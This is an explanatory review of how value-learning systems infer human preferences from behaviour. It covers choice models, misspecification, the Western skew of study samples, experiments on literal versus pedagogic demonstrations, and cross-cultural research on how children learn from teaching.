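# Cultural variation in teaching and intention reading, and what it means for machines that learn values from people

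## How machines infer values from behaviour, and whose behaviour the models were tested on

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that deals with machines that infer what people want from their behaviour, ratings or words, instead of following a goal written in advance. The approach exists because goals are hard to write down. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that engineers often struggle to specify the right goal for a task by hand. A machine that learns values needs assumptions about how people act on what they want, how they teach and how they express intentions. Much of the evidence for such assumptions comes from Europe and North America. If people elsewhere do these things differently, a machine that uses the same assumptions everywhere will sometimes get their wishes wrong.

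A phone assistant that plans walking routes might record its owner taking a river path to the station on three mornings, although the path takes fifteen minutes and the main road takes ten. She may like the river, she may wrongly believe that the road is closed, or she may have been teaching a guest the way. The recorded route would be the same in all three cases. What the assistant should conclude depends on its human model, which is its explicit or learned assumption about how a person's values produce the behaviour it observes.

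### From behaviour back to values

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where the human model comes in:

P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(values) is how plausible certain values were before the system observed any behaviour. P(behaviour | values), the human model, is how likely a person with those values would be to act this way. The human model predicts behaviour from values, and the system uses it to work backwards from behaviour to values. Because the system observes only the behaviour, an error in the human model leads to an error in the values it infers.

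Researchers usually express values as a reward function, a numerical description of how good each outcome or action is for a person. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way and estimates the reward function from observed behaviour. Its usual human model is a choice rule, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

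P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Choice consistency, β, measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more. Suppose the river path is worth one unit more to the walker than the road. If β is 0, she picks at random and takes the river path half the time. If β is 1, she takes it on 73% of mornings, and if β is 5, on more than 99%.

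The same number, β, determines how much the assistant may conclude from three walks. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the river is better by one unit or that the road is. Each river walk multiplies the odds in favour of the river by exp(β). After three river walks, the odds are about 4 to 3 if β is 0.1, 20 to 1 if β is 1, and over three million to 1 if β is 5. An assistant that sets β too high will be nearly certain on weak evidence.

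β and reward enter the formula only as a product. Someone with strong tastes and erratic choices can therefore look exactly like someone with mild tastes and steady choices, and researchers have proved more generally that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their style of acting on them.

This rule is attractive because it is simple and has already been used outside AI. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists work that used it to explain how people bet and which parts of an advert they look at. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for using it. The rule is the best way to choose for an agent that starts out indifferent between its options and can spend only limited effort (measured by β) on finding out which is best.

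For comparisons between two options the rule takes a shorter form, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × R(A)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))]

R(A) is the total reward of option A. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of a system at work and marks the better one. The paper compares the calculation to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts who will win. The person may also mark the clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and pairs marked impossible to compare are left out of the data. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) writes the formula without β, which is equivalent to giving every rater a β of 1. The model is still in ordinary use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests it for training a simulated robot arm, alongside a related model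 for ranking longer lists. The preference labels in that paper come from a vision-language model, an AI system that handles images and text, so a rule about human choice is now also used to describe the choices of a machine that replaces the human rater.

Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to almost anything a person does around a robot, including pushing it away and switching it off, by treating each action as a choice from a set of alternatives. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines these sets for six kinds of feedback. A rating is a choice of one number on a scale, and a correction is a choice among possible changes to what the machine did. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means a seven out of ten carries the same information whoever gives it, unless the engineer makes the model differ from person to person.

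### When the human model is wrong

Researchers in the field don't believe that the choice rule is literally true of people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine the three most common models of human behaviour and state that the real relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them. They call this mismatch misspecification, and its practical importance depends on how much harm it does.

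*Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person on a grid who could walk to a reward at the bottom or another at the top, but who plans at most four steps ahead and so sees only the one at the bottom. A system that applies the choice rule with β set to 10 observes the person going down and infers that the top reward cannot be worth much more. In the paper's wider simulations, the kind of irrationality made some difference to inference when the system knew which kind it was dealing with, but using the wrong human model did far more damage. Odd behaviour is therefore not much of an obstacle when the system knows what causes it, such as short-sighted planning.

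Errors in β alone can also distort the learned reward. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), earlier work typically fixed β at a constant for every type of feedback. The paper's simulations and user study show that the distortion can be severe when β is set too high. Fitting β to data from real people improved the results, even when those people departed systematically from the choice rule. However, a β fitted to one set of people helps with others only if they choose about as consistently.

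Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the human model guarantees a small error in the inferred values. In the worst case it does not. They prove that for tasks with continuous actions one can always construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model, and whose inferred reward is nevertheless wildly wrong. The construction is contrived, since it bends the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the system happened to observe. Under a further condition they obtain a reassuring result:

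expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to reward. Improving the human model proportionally lowers the upper bound on the error.

Manners could matter to the condition, which is roughly that as the reward of something rises, an option that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla: making chocolate better should never push that person to vanilla. But a guest might decline food she does not want, accept food she mildly wants, and out of modesty decline the dish she wants most. Declining becomes less likely and then more likely as her appetite grows, so the guarantee no longer covers her.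 Hong and colleagues checked simulated biases such as short-sightedness, along with one bias derived from real demonstrations, and found that small errors in the model led to only small errors in the inferred reward. Those biases were mistakes in planning, whereas a social rule about what one may show is a different kind of departure from the model, and may be a large one.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) observes that if the choice rule cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot recover an unknown reward from their behaviour. Researchers could test the rule in any community by giving people a task with known payoffs and checking whether it explains their choices.

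### Language models as models of people

In inverse reinforcement learning the human model is an equation. An engineer can read it, argue with it and replace it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, contain no such equation for how people express what they want. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, describe two stages at which people leave their mark. During pre-training the system acquires most of its knowledge from huge collections of text, and in a later process called alignment, developers shift it towards certain preferences. Whatever the system has picked up about how a tired or polite person phrases a request lies in the statistics of that text and feedback. (The two-option rule often returns at the feedback stage, when developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of answers.)

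An implicit model can be richer than a one-line formula because it may hold different patterns for different speakers, but it is harder to inspect. It also depends on who wrote the training text and who did the rating. Mihalcea and colleagues note that scraping the web leaves out communities with little or no internet access, which they put at 37% of the world's population. They also cite a survey of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where researchers hire people for small tasks such as labelling data. The survey found that 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% in India.

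Tests of the implicit model can have the same slant. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) measures how well AI agents simulate the participants of psychology experiments. Its 12 original studies date from 1946 to 2007, and their participants were mostly students in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. The benchmark adds 36 replications, some from other countries, but a good score still does not necessarily mean agreement with humanity at large, according to its documentation.

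### Who took part in the research

In 2010, the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations that psychologists study most. *Word learning in the field* cites the best-known figure, that 96% of participants in six American journals between 2003 and 2007 came from WEIRD societies, which hold 12% of humanity. A follow-up covering 2014 to 2018 found the share unchanged.

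Developmental psychology matters most here, because theories of how people teach and learn from demonstrations draw heavily on experiments with children. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* (Stengelin, 2026) reports that over 90% of publications come from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, but this figure is based on an old count of leading journals from 2006 to 2010. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) coded 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. In the developmental journal, 73 of 116 samples (62.9%) were Western, 16 came from Asia, 10 from Latin America and two from Africa, while nine had no stated origin. Some of the difference between the two reports may reflect progress, but the newer review covers only one developmental journal. It also counts a study in three countries as three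 samples, so a few large international projects can raise the non-Western share substantially.

Missing information is a separate problem. *Automated Infant Eye Tracking*, a review of studies that record where babies look, found that 27.2% of the studies did not report where their participants came from.

Research on human-robot interaction has even larger gaps in reporting. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the field's main conference between 2006 and 2022. Only 259 reported where they took place, and 203 of the 272 locations they gave (74.6%) were in Western countries. Even fewer studies reported participants' nationality. Of the 9,977 participants whose nationality was known, 7,902 (79.2%) were Western, including 6,363 Americans, and more than half of the rest were Japanese. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through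 Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of 33 studies that used virtual or augmented reality, counts 616 university students among the participants and reports that people from non-Western cultures were rarely included.

Computing research more broadly shows a similar pattern. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,768 papers from CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, and found that 73% of the findings were based on Western samples. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares this with 84% for FAccT, a conference on fairness in algorithms, and 37% for ICWSM, a conference on social media. The range suggests that the skew depends partly on how a field gets its data.

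A narrow sample does less harm when a study limits its conclusions to the population it sampled, but studies often generalize further. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) reviewed user studies of systems that explain their decisions. Of 75 papers that did not explicitly limit their conclusions to a particular population, 56 had sampled only one country or region.

The evidence on reward learning itself comes from individual studies, whose samples vary widely. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) relied on 17 people, mostly computer science students. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) had 21 participants in one study and nine in another, all from the researchers' own institution. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recruited a much larger sample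 of 3,256 people through Mechanical Turk, but did not ask where they lived. Its five questions covered age range, gender, computer type, input device and whether they were taking part for the first time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which found volunteers through a public advertisement, lists gender and age among the personal details it collected, but not nationality.

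Some studies have recruited people from many countries. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) trained a system on feedback from 109 people of 21 nationalities in 13 countries, though all were acquaintances of the research team and may have similar education and habits despite their different nationalities. Outside reward learning, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) recruited 1,100 people in ten countries for a study of chatbots. Broad recruitment is therefore feasible, at least for short online tasks.

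### What a comparison between communities can show

Most of the reviews above sort people by country because that is the information papers give, but a finding about one village or ethnic group can't be taken as a finding about a whole country. Linxen and colleagues warn that sorting by country hides differences of class, income and race within each one. Stengelin similarly notes that the families who bring children to Western laboratories are mostly urban, well educated and comfortably off, and that some East Asian societies outside the WEIRD label share many of their features, such as formal schooling. When a study finds a difference between an American city and a farming village, schooling or town life may explain it just as well as national culture.

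Variation within a community can also exceed variation between communities. Suppose the average β is 1.0 in one town and 1.2 in another, while individuals in both range from 0.2 to 3. Even if the difference in averages is real, a machine could infer very little from it about any one person. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites one experiment in which people in the United States and China differed in how much initiative they wanted from a robot, and another in which individuals' own cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of how far they included robots socially. A system that replaced its single model of all humans with one model per country could therefore still make the mistake of treating different people within each country as alike.

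People may hold different values, in which case the reward function differs. They may also hold the same values but show them differently, in which case the reward function is the same and the human model has to change. The marshmallow task, discussed in Stengelin's review, shows how easily the two can be confused. In this task, a child can eat one treat now or wait for a better reward. Preschoolers in post-industrial societies typically find waiting hard, while children of the Nso, a people in Cameroon, appear to find it much easier. A system whose human model was based on children in post-industrial societies would see a Nso child wait and infer that the child values the later reward very highly, even if the child likes sweets no more than anyone else and is simply better at waiting.

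People may also differ in how they read others. This affects what they learn from a demonstration, what they think a robot is about to do, and how they expect an observer to interpret their own actions. The samples here are also narrow. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) studied how well people understand a robot's signals about its intentions, and 86.6% of its 97 online participants came from European countries, 67% from Germany alone.

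The walker by the river is a literal demonstrator when she is alone, meaning that she simply does the task. When she has a guest to instruct, she becomes a pedagogic demonstrator, who chooses actions to inform an observer, and she might take a route she does not much like because it is easier to remember. If the assistant mistakes that lesson for an ordinary walk, it will wrongly infer that she is fond of the river.

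## A grid game in which demonstrations are or are not meant as lessons

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models the difference between a literal and a pedagogic demonstrator mathematically and tests the model on people. Its everyday example of teaching is a cook who makes sure a beginner sees her wash her hands after touching raw chicken, to show that the meat must not touch other food.

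In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) reused the data from one of these experiments to ask what a robot should assume when it is unclear whether a demonstrator is trying to teach. The answer depends partly on how many people teach, which may differ between societies.

### Doing the task and showing it

Ho and colleagues recruited sixty people through Mechanical Turk and had them move across a grid of coloured tiles. The yellow goal tile was worth 10 points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe (0 points). Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or dangerous (−2 points), independently of the other colours, so there were eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents.

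Participants began with eight pairs of practice rounds, one pair for each reward function. In the first round of each pair they learned which colours lost them points, and in the second they applied this to a new grid without feedback. The researchers then split them into two groups and told both groups which colours were safe. The "Do" group just played for points. The "Show" group also played for points, but was told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the observer's points would count towards the bonus of the participant being watched. The researchers excluded two of the sixty participants because of missing data.

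The Do group took efficient routes to the goal. The Show group wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 in the Do group. Going back to an orange tile is pointless for someone who only wants to reach the goal, but an observer can learn from it that orange is harmless. The extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. Outside the game, extra steps usually take time or effort, so people may teach less readily than they did in the game.

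In a companion experiment with another sixty people, the lesson was which of three locations held the reward. Reaching the location would have revealed it anyway, but people in the Show group more often chose a path that pointed to the right location early on (an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the other group). They also swerved more on the way to one location where the model had predicted no difference between the groups, an early hint that people have ways of teaching that the model lacks.

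Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations from the tile game to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that every demonstrator is only doing the task. It recovered the reward functions more accurately from the Show group's demonstrations than from the Do group's. A machine can therefore benefit from teaching even if its algorithm doesn't account for the demonstrator's intent to teach.

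### Four models and a ranking

The formal models build on one another. Below, d is a demonstration, r is a reward function and r(d) is the total reward of d under r. All reward functions are equally plausible at the start.

- Literal human: H₀(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))
- Literal robot: R₀(r | d) ∝ H₀(d | r)
- Pedagogic human: H₁(d | r) ∝ R₀(r | d)
- Pedagogic robot: R₁(r | d) ∝ H₁(d | r)

The literal human follows the choice rule from the previous section with β set to 1. The literal robot applies Bayes' rule, assuming that people behave this way. The pedagogic human picks demonstrations from which a literal robot would infer the right reward function, and the pedagogic robot applies Bayes' rule, assuming that people choose demonstrations this way. Each robot then chooses the reward function that is most probable under its own assumption.

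For the grid game, Milli and Dragan used a version in which the pedagogic human cares about points as well as teaching:

reward for a step = points for the step + κ × increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function

The number κ says how much weight the person gives to teaching. At κ = 0 she ignores the observer.

The pedagogic robot relies on pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a knowledgeable helper picked the evidence to lead a learner to the right conclusion. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with someone teaching the concept "even numbers" by example. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, and drawing at random from a limited stock of even numbers, with repeats allowed, is equally likely to produce either. But a beginner shown the first set would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2", so a helpful teacher chooses the second.

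Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. A person demonstrates a route. If grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement whether or not she is teaching. If grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator, who isn't teaching, has no preference and crosses it half the time. A pedagogic demonstrator always crosses it, because nothing else would show that it is allowed. If the robot starts from even odds and sees her take the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of demonstrator it assumes she is. A literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is, puts it at zero. If she wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot's certainty is unjustified, because she might have taken the pavement even if grass were allowed.

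Milli and Dragan treat such cases as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff but only the human knows the reward function. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to act informatively and the robot a reason to learn. When the robot learns from demonstrations, the human first demonstrates, and then the robot either acts or states its estimate of the reward function. The payoff is the reward the robot collects or the accuracy of its estimate.

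Writing U for the payoff, they prove that in every game of this kind

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best possible partner for a pedagogic human, so swapping in a literal robot cannot help.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because she adapts her behaviour to that robot.
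3. The literal robot is by definition the best possible partner for a literal human, so swapping in a pedagogic robot cannot help.

The second step does not require people to teach perfectly. It only requires that their attempts to teach do no harm.

In the simple grass example, the robot's error can be measured as the squared difference between its probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if not), averaged over the two equally likely rules. The error is 0 when the human and robot are both pedagogic, 0.056 when the human is pedagogic and the robot literal, 0.167 when both are literal, and 0.25 when the human is literal and the robot pedagogic.

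Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice. For a designer who wants to limit the worst case, this follows from the ranking, because both robots do worst with a literal human, and the literal robot does at least as well with that human as the pedagogic robot does. But a pedagogic human and a pedagogic robot together get the highest payoff, so a designer who knew that nearly all users teach could reasonably prefer the pedagogic robot.

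### Real teachers did not behave like the model

Milli and Dragan next gave both robots the real participants' demonstrations and counted how often each robot identified the true reward function. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with doers than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot was more accurate when Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers did not behave like the model.

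One possible reason is that some people asked to teach simply do the task. The literal model better described 89.7% of the doers, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teachers. Each group had about thirty people, so the gap amounts to roughly six participants.

Milli and Dragan also let simulated people mix the two styles, choosing at each step whether to act as a teacher or a doer. A half-and-half mixture best fitted the Show group as a whole. When every simulated person used that mixture, the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time. When each instead used the mixture estimated for one real participant, its accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. Many of the individual estimates lay towards one extreme or the other, so a robot tuned to the group average did not fit a typical member of the group.

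This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching and learning generalizable abstractions*, found a similar gap in a different task. They gave 151 people three short bead patterns and asked them to design one ten-bead necklace from which a learner could work out all three. Pedagogical sampling described their designs better than a random choice among valid necklaces, mainly because it favours simple designs that allow fewer wrong interpretations. People's designs were even simpler than the model's. When another 295 people tried to work out the patterns, they recovered more from the human designs than from the model's, so human teachers evidently know something about learners that the model leaves out.

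Ham and colleagues accepted only residents of the United States. Ho and colleagues do not report where their participants lived, but most were probably American, since most workers on the platform they used are. The differences between individuals therefore come from a fairly narrow population. A designer cannot learn from either study how people elsewhere would respond when asked to show someone a task, or how often they would teach without being asked.

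### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer values less accurately.

Their counterexample is abstract, but walkers in parks can illustrate it. In parks where walking on the grass is allowed, two walkers cross the grass and one keeps to the pavement. In parks where it is forbidden, two walkers keep to the pavement and four make a wide detour around the lawn. Two models make the same predictions for the parks that allow it. For the others, model A predicts pavement one third of the time and a detour two thirds of the time, which matches what happened. Model B reverses these fractions. Model A is clearly the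 better predictor, since it makes the nine walks four times as probable as model B does.

Now a robot has to work backwards from each walk to the rule, starting from even odds. Walks across the grass and wide detours give the rule away under both models, so only the three pavement walks matter. Under model A, a pavement walk leaves the odds even. Under model B, it makes "forbidden" twice as likely as "allowed". Two of the three pavement walks did come from parks that forbid walking on the grass, so model B does better. It gives the three correct answers a joint probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148, against 0.125 for model A. (The published proof has a cube where the square belongs, which would reverse this comparison, but the claim itself is correct.)

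Model B wins because its mistake offsets the robot's mistaken assumption that the two rules were equally common. Six of the nine walks took place where grass was forbidden. With the right starting odds, model A would win by 0.148 to 0.128. A human model can do well in one place because its errors happen to cancel, and do badly in another where the rules or the people are different. Besides checking how well a model predicts behaviour, designers need to check whether it recovers values they already know, in each community where they plan to use it.

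### The same walk in two communities

The following figures are an illustration, not data. Imagine two towns, Arden and Brill, whose residents have the same tastes and the same habits except that 80% of demonstrators in Arden are teaching, against 20% in Brill. If a share q of people teach and grass is allowed, a walker takes the pavement with probability (1 − q)/2, because only those who are not teaching ever do so, and they do it half the time. If grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. Starting from even odds, one pavement walk leaves

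P(grass is allowed) = (1 − q) / (3 − q)

The figure is 9% in Arden and 29% in Brill. After pavement walks by three different people, it falls to 0.1% in Arden and 6% in Brill. If one person takes all three walks, it falls only to 2% in Arden and 9% in Brill. The evidence is weaker in that case because someone who was not teaching on the first walk is probably not teaching on the third either.

Suppose a robot asks its owner whenever its probability lies between 10% and 90%, and otherwise acts on its best guess. After one pavement walk, a robot built for Brill would ask and a robot built for Arden would not. If the Arden robot moved to Brill, it would stay off the grass without asking, even though its owner would have been happy for it to cross. If the Brill robot moved to Arden, it would only ask some unnecessary questions. In this example the mistake lasts only until someone walks across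 the grass, which settles the matter, but real evidence is seldom so clear.

The table gives the average squared error after one demonstration, calculated as before.

| What the robot assumes | Error in Arden (80% teach) | Error in Brill (20% teach) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody teaches (literal robot) | 0.078 | 0.144 |
| Everyone teaches (pedagogic robot) | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| The town's true share teaches | 0.045 | 0.143 |
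| The other town's share teaches | 0.066 | 0.169 |

The literal robot does better in Brill, and the pedagogic robot does better in Arden. With these numbers, the two robots do equally well when 60% of people teach. In Brill, the literal robot does almost as well as one that knows the true share of people who teach, so measuring that share would help only a little there and more in Arden.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue for the pedagogic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants shape 1, but the robot thinks it has only a 20% chance of being the goal. She places a block at the side. That move also fits shape 2, so the literal robot raises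 its estimate only to 33%, puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. She had no move that would have prevented this. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial estimate for shape 1 is below one third, however rational it assumes she is.

A pedagogic robot reasons that a person who wanted shape 2 could have placed her block on top to signal it, without losing anything. It therefore takes the block at the side as a signal for shape 1 and completes that shape. In this sense the robot is corrigible, meaning that the person can correct it.

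The pedagogic robot can misread a person who is not signalling. Someone who wants shape 2 and gives no thought to the robot will place her block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then build shape 1. With the 20% starting estimate, the payoffs in the paper imply that the pedagogic robot succeeds every time with people who teach and 60% of the time with people who don't. By the same calculation, the literal robot succeeds 80% of the time with either group. The pedagogic robot is therefore the better choice if more than half of its users teach.

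Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, however accurate its model of humans is. This helps someone who knows how the robot will interpret her moves, but a person who does not know the convention can influence the robot without being able to steer it. The evidence so far is mathematical and computational, so we do not yet know how many people would pick up the convention without instruction.

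### How much harm a wrong human model can do

A human model can be wrong in ways other than misjudging who is teaching. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied many kinds of error and reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong, Bhatia and Dragan. They measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank all possible ways of behaving. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree and at most 1. For a broad class of human models, including the usual choice rule, they prove that even a tiny discrepancy between real and predicted behaviour can produce an error arbitrarily close to 1.

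A mistake about the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward because it comes later, is just as dangerous in theory. So is a mistake about how actions lead to outcomes. If the system is wrong about either by any amount, it can no longer guarantee an error below 0.5, which is already very large.

Suppose we pay someone a bonus for entering a room and take back an adjusted sum when she leaves. If the adjustment matches her discount rate exactly, the two payments cancel and her behaviour does not change, so no observer could detect them. An observer who has her discount rate slightly wrong will think that certain payments cancel when they do not. Because the payments can be arbitrarily large, even a small mismatch can lead to a large error about what she wants. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably, so it is unrealistic to expect to know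 the rate exactly for any population.

A wrong value of β, by contrast, is harmless in this analysis because it rescales the inferred reward function without changing the ranking. This is consistent with the distortions described in the previous section, because the theorem applies only to a system that knows exactly how often one person takes each action in every situation.

Skalse and Abate argue that the reassuring bound Hong and colleagues derived can be misleading because it measures the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the person's priorities, while two sets of very small rewards can be numerically close but rank everything in opposite order. The bound also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

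The pessimistic theorems, however, are about guarantees, which a single contrived counterexample can disprove. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out implausible reward functions in advance might avoid some of the negative results.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative about ordinary cases, but the one with real demonstrations could not show the effect of differences between individuals, which made the pedagogic robot perform much worse. In that experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues then merged the ten players into one average player, which removed those differences.

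*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) deals with robots that are wrong about which options a person had. A shopper may take the product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that does not realise this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, this kind of mistake leads a robot to take a person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of what she wants. Custom can also remove options. If residents of a town never walk past a house in mourning, a newly arrived robot might infer from their detours that they enjoy the longer street.

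People who are still learning a task pose a further problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if an observer knows only that the learner's choices will become nearly as good, on average, as the best fixed strategy, he can work out the learner's favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how the other actions compare. A robot would need that information to help when the favourite action is unavailable.

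Errors can also grow after the learning is over. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward function learned from people's judgements of a system's answers as a blend of what makes answers acceptable and some irrelevant feature that the judges happened to reward. Length could be such a feature if the longer answers in the original data were usually also better. Among new users, for whom length and quality go together less often, a system trained to maximize the learned reward will produce long answers that people do not want. The paper constructs a simple case in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well. Moving a system from the community that judged its answers to another could similarly weaken the link between the irrelevant feature and quality.

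### Asking instead of assuming

A robot that cannot tell whether someone is teaching could ask. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) looks for gaps in what the person has taught and has the robot ask her to choose between options that would fill them. This requires the robot to recognise when its evidence is weak, and a pedagogic robot that has mistaken an ordinary walk for a lesson will not recognise that it needs to ask. The robot could also estimate each person's style of demonstrating.

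Language models face the same difficulty with instructions. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models released in 2025 build block structures for two imaginary speakers. Pragmatic Pia left out a colour or a number only when the context supplied it. Literal Lisa left out just as much, but the obvious guess from context was wrong for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Under this scoring, a builder should ask whenever its guess has less than a 75% chance of being right, so it should always ask Lisa and never ask Pia.

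None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either speaker and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia about 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 8.5 and 9.5. Both were more accurate than GPT-5.1 (85.6% and 89.4%) but wasted points on questions to Pia. In a separate test without questions, all three models did distinguish somewhat between the speakers, reporting less confidence in their guesses with Lisa, although for Claude the drop was very small.

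Human builders did adjust their questions, asking on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered them. These percentages exclude the half of the sample who never asked. When Bila and colleagues had the models comment on the two speakers afterwards, their comments wrongly faulted Lisa for omitting information more often than Pia did.

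## What toddlers in Mayan villages and American cities infer from a demonstration

The pedagogic robot in the grid game draws conclusions from what a demonstrator leaves out, and young children do something similar. If children everywhere do this, at least one part of the human model may hold across communities. But if they do it only because the adults around them teach a lot, people from other communities may interpret demonstrations differently, and perhaps give them differently too. Psychologists have tested this with toys, videos and recorded voices, sometimes in places where adults rarely give small children lessons.

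### Natural pedagogy

A learner normally needs many experiences before she can generalize, because each one concerns a single object at one place and time. But a child who watches an adult show her how to open a milk carton learns from that one demonstration how to open all cartons of that kind. Csibra and Gergely argue in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that human communication evolved partly to pass on general knowledge in this way, and that infants come prepared to receive it.

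According to the theory of natural pedagogy, adults mark teaching with ostensive cues, which signal that an action or remark is meant for the learner. Eye contact is the most obvious one. Another is infant-directed speech, the higher, slower and more melodic speech that many adults use with babies. Infants pay special attention to these cues, then expect the adult to refer to something, often by looking or pointing at it, and expect to learn something general about it.

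Expecting general knowledge affects what infants infer about preferences. Csibra and Gergely describe research in which 18-month-olds saw an adult react with pleasure or displeasure to an object. When the adult addressed the reaction to them, the infants treated the object as good or bad in itself and expected other people to feel the same way. When they only happened to see the reaction, they took it as that adult's own taste. A value-learning system has to choose between the same two interpretations. A father who beams at a bowl of lentils while feeding his daughter may be teaching her that lentils are good to eat. A system that took his smile as a sign of his own tastes could badly misjudge what he wants to eat.

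Csibra and Gergely accept that their theory would fail if teaching were only a Western custom, as many anthropologists believe it is. They reply that although verbal explanation and regular coaching are rare in traditional societies, adults there still demonstrate things to children.

### Why an omission is informative

A child can tell from an ostensive cue that an adult is addressing her. If she also assumes pedagogical sampling, as the pedagogic robot does, she can conclude more from the lesson, because she will expect the adult to have shown her everything worth knowing about a new toy.

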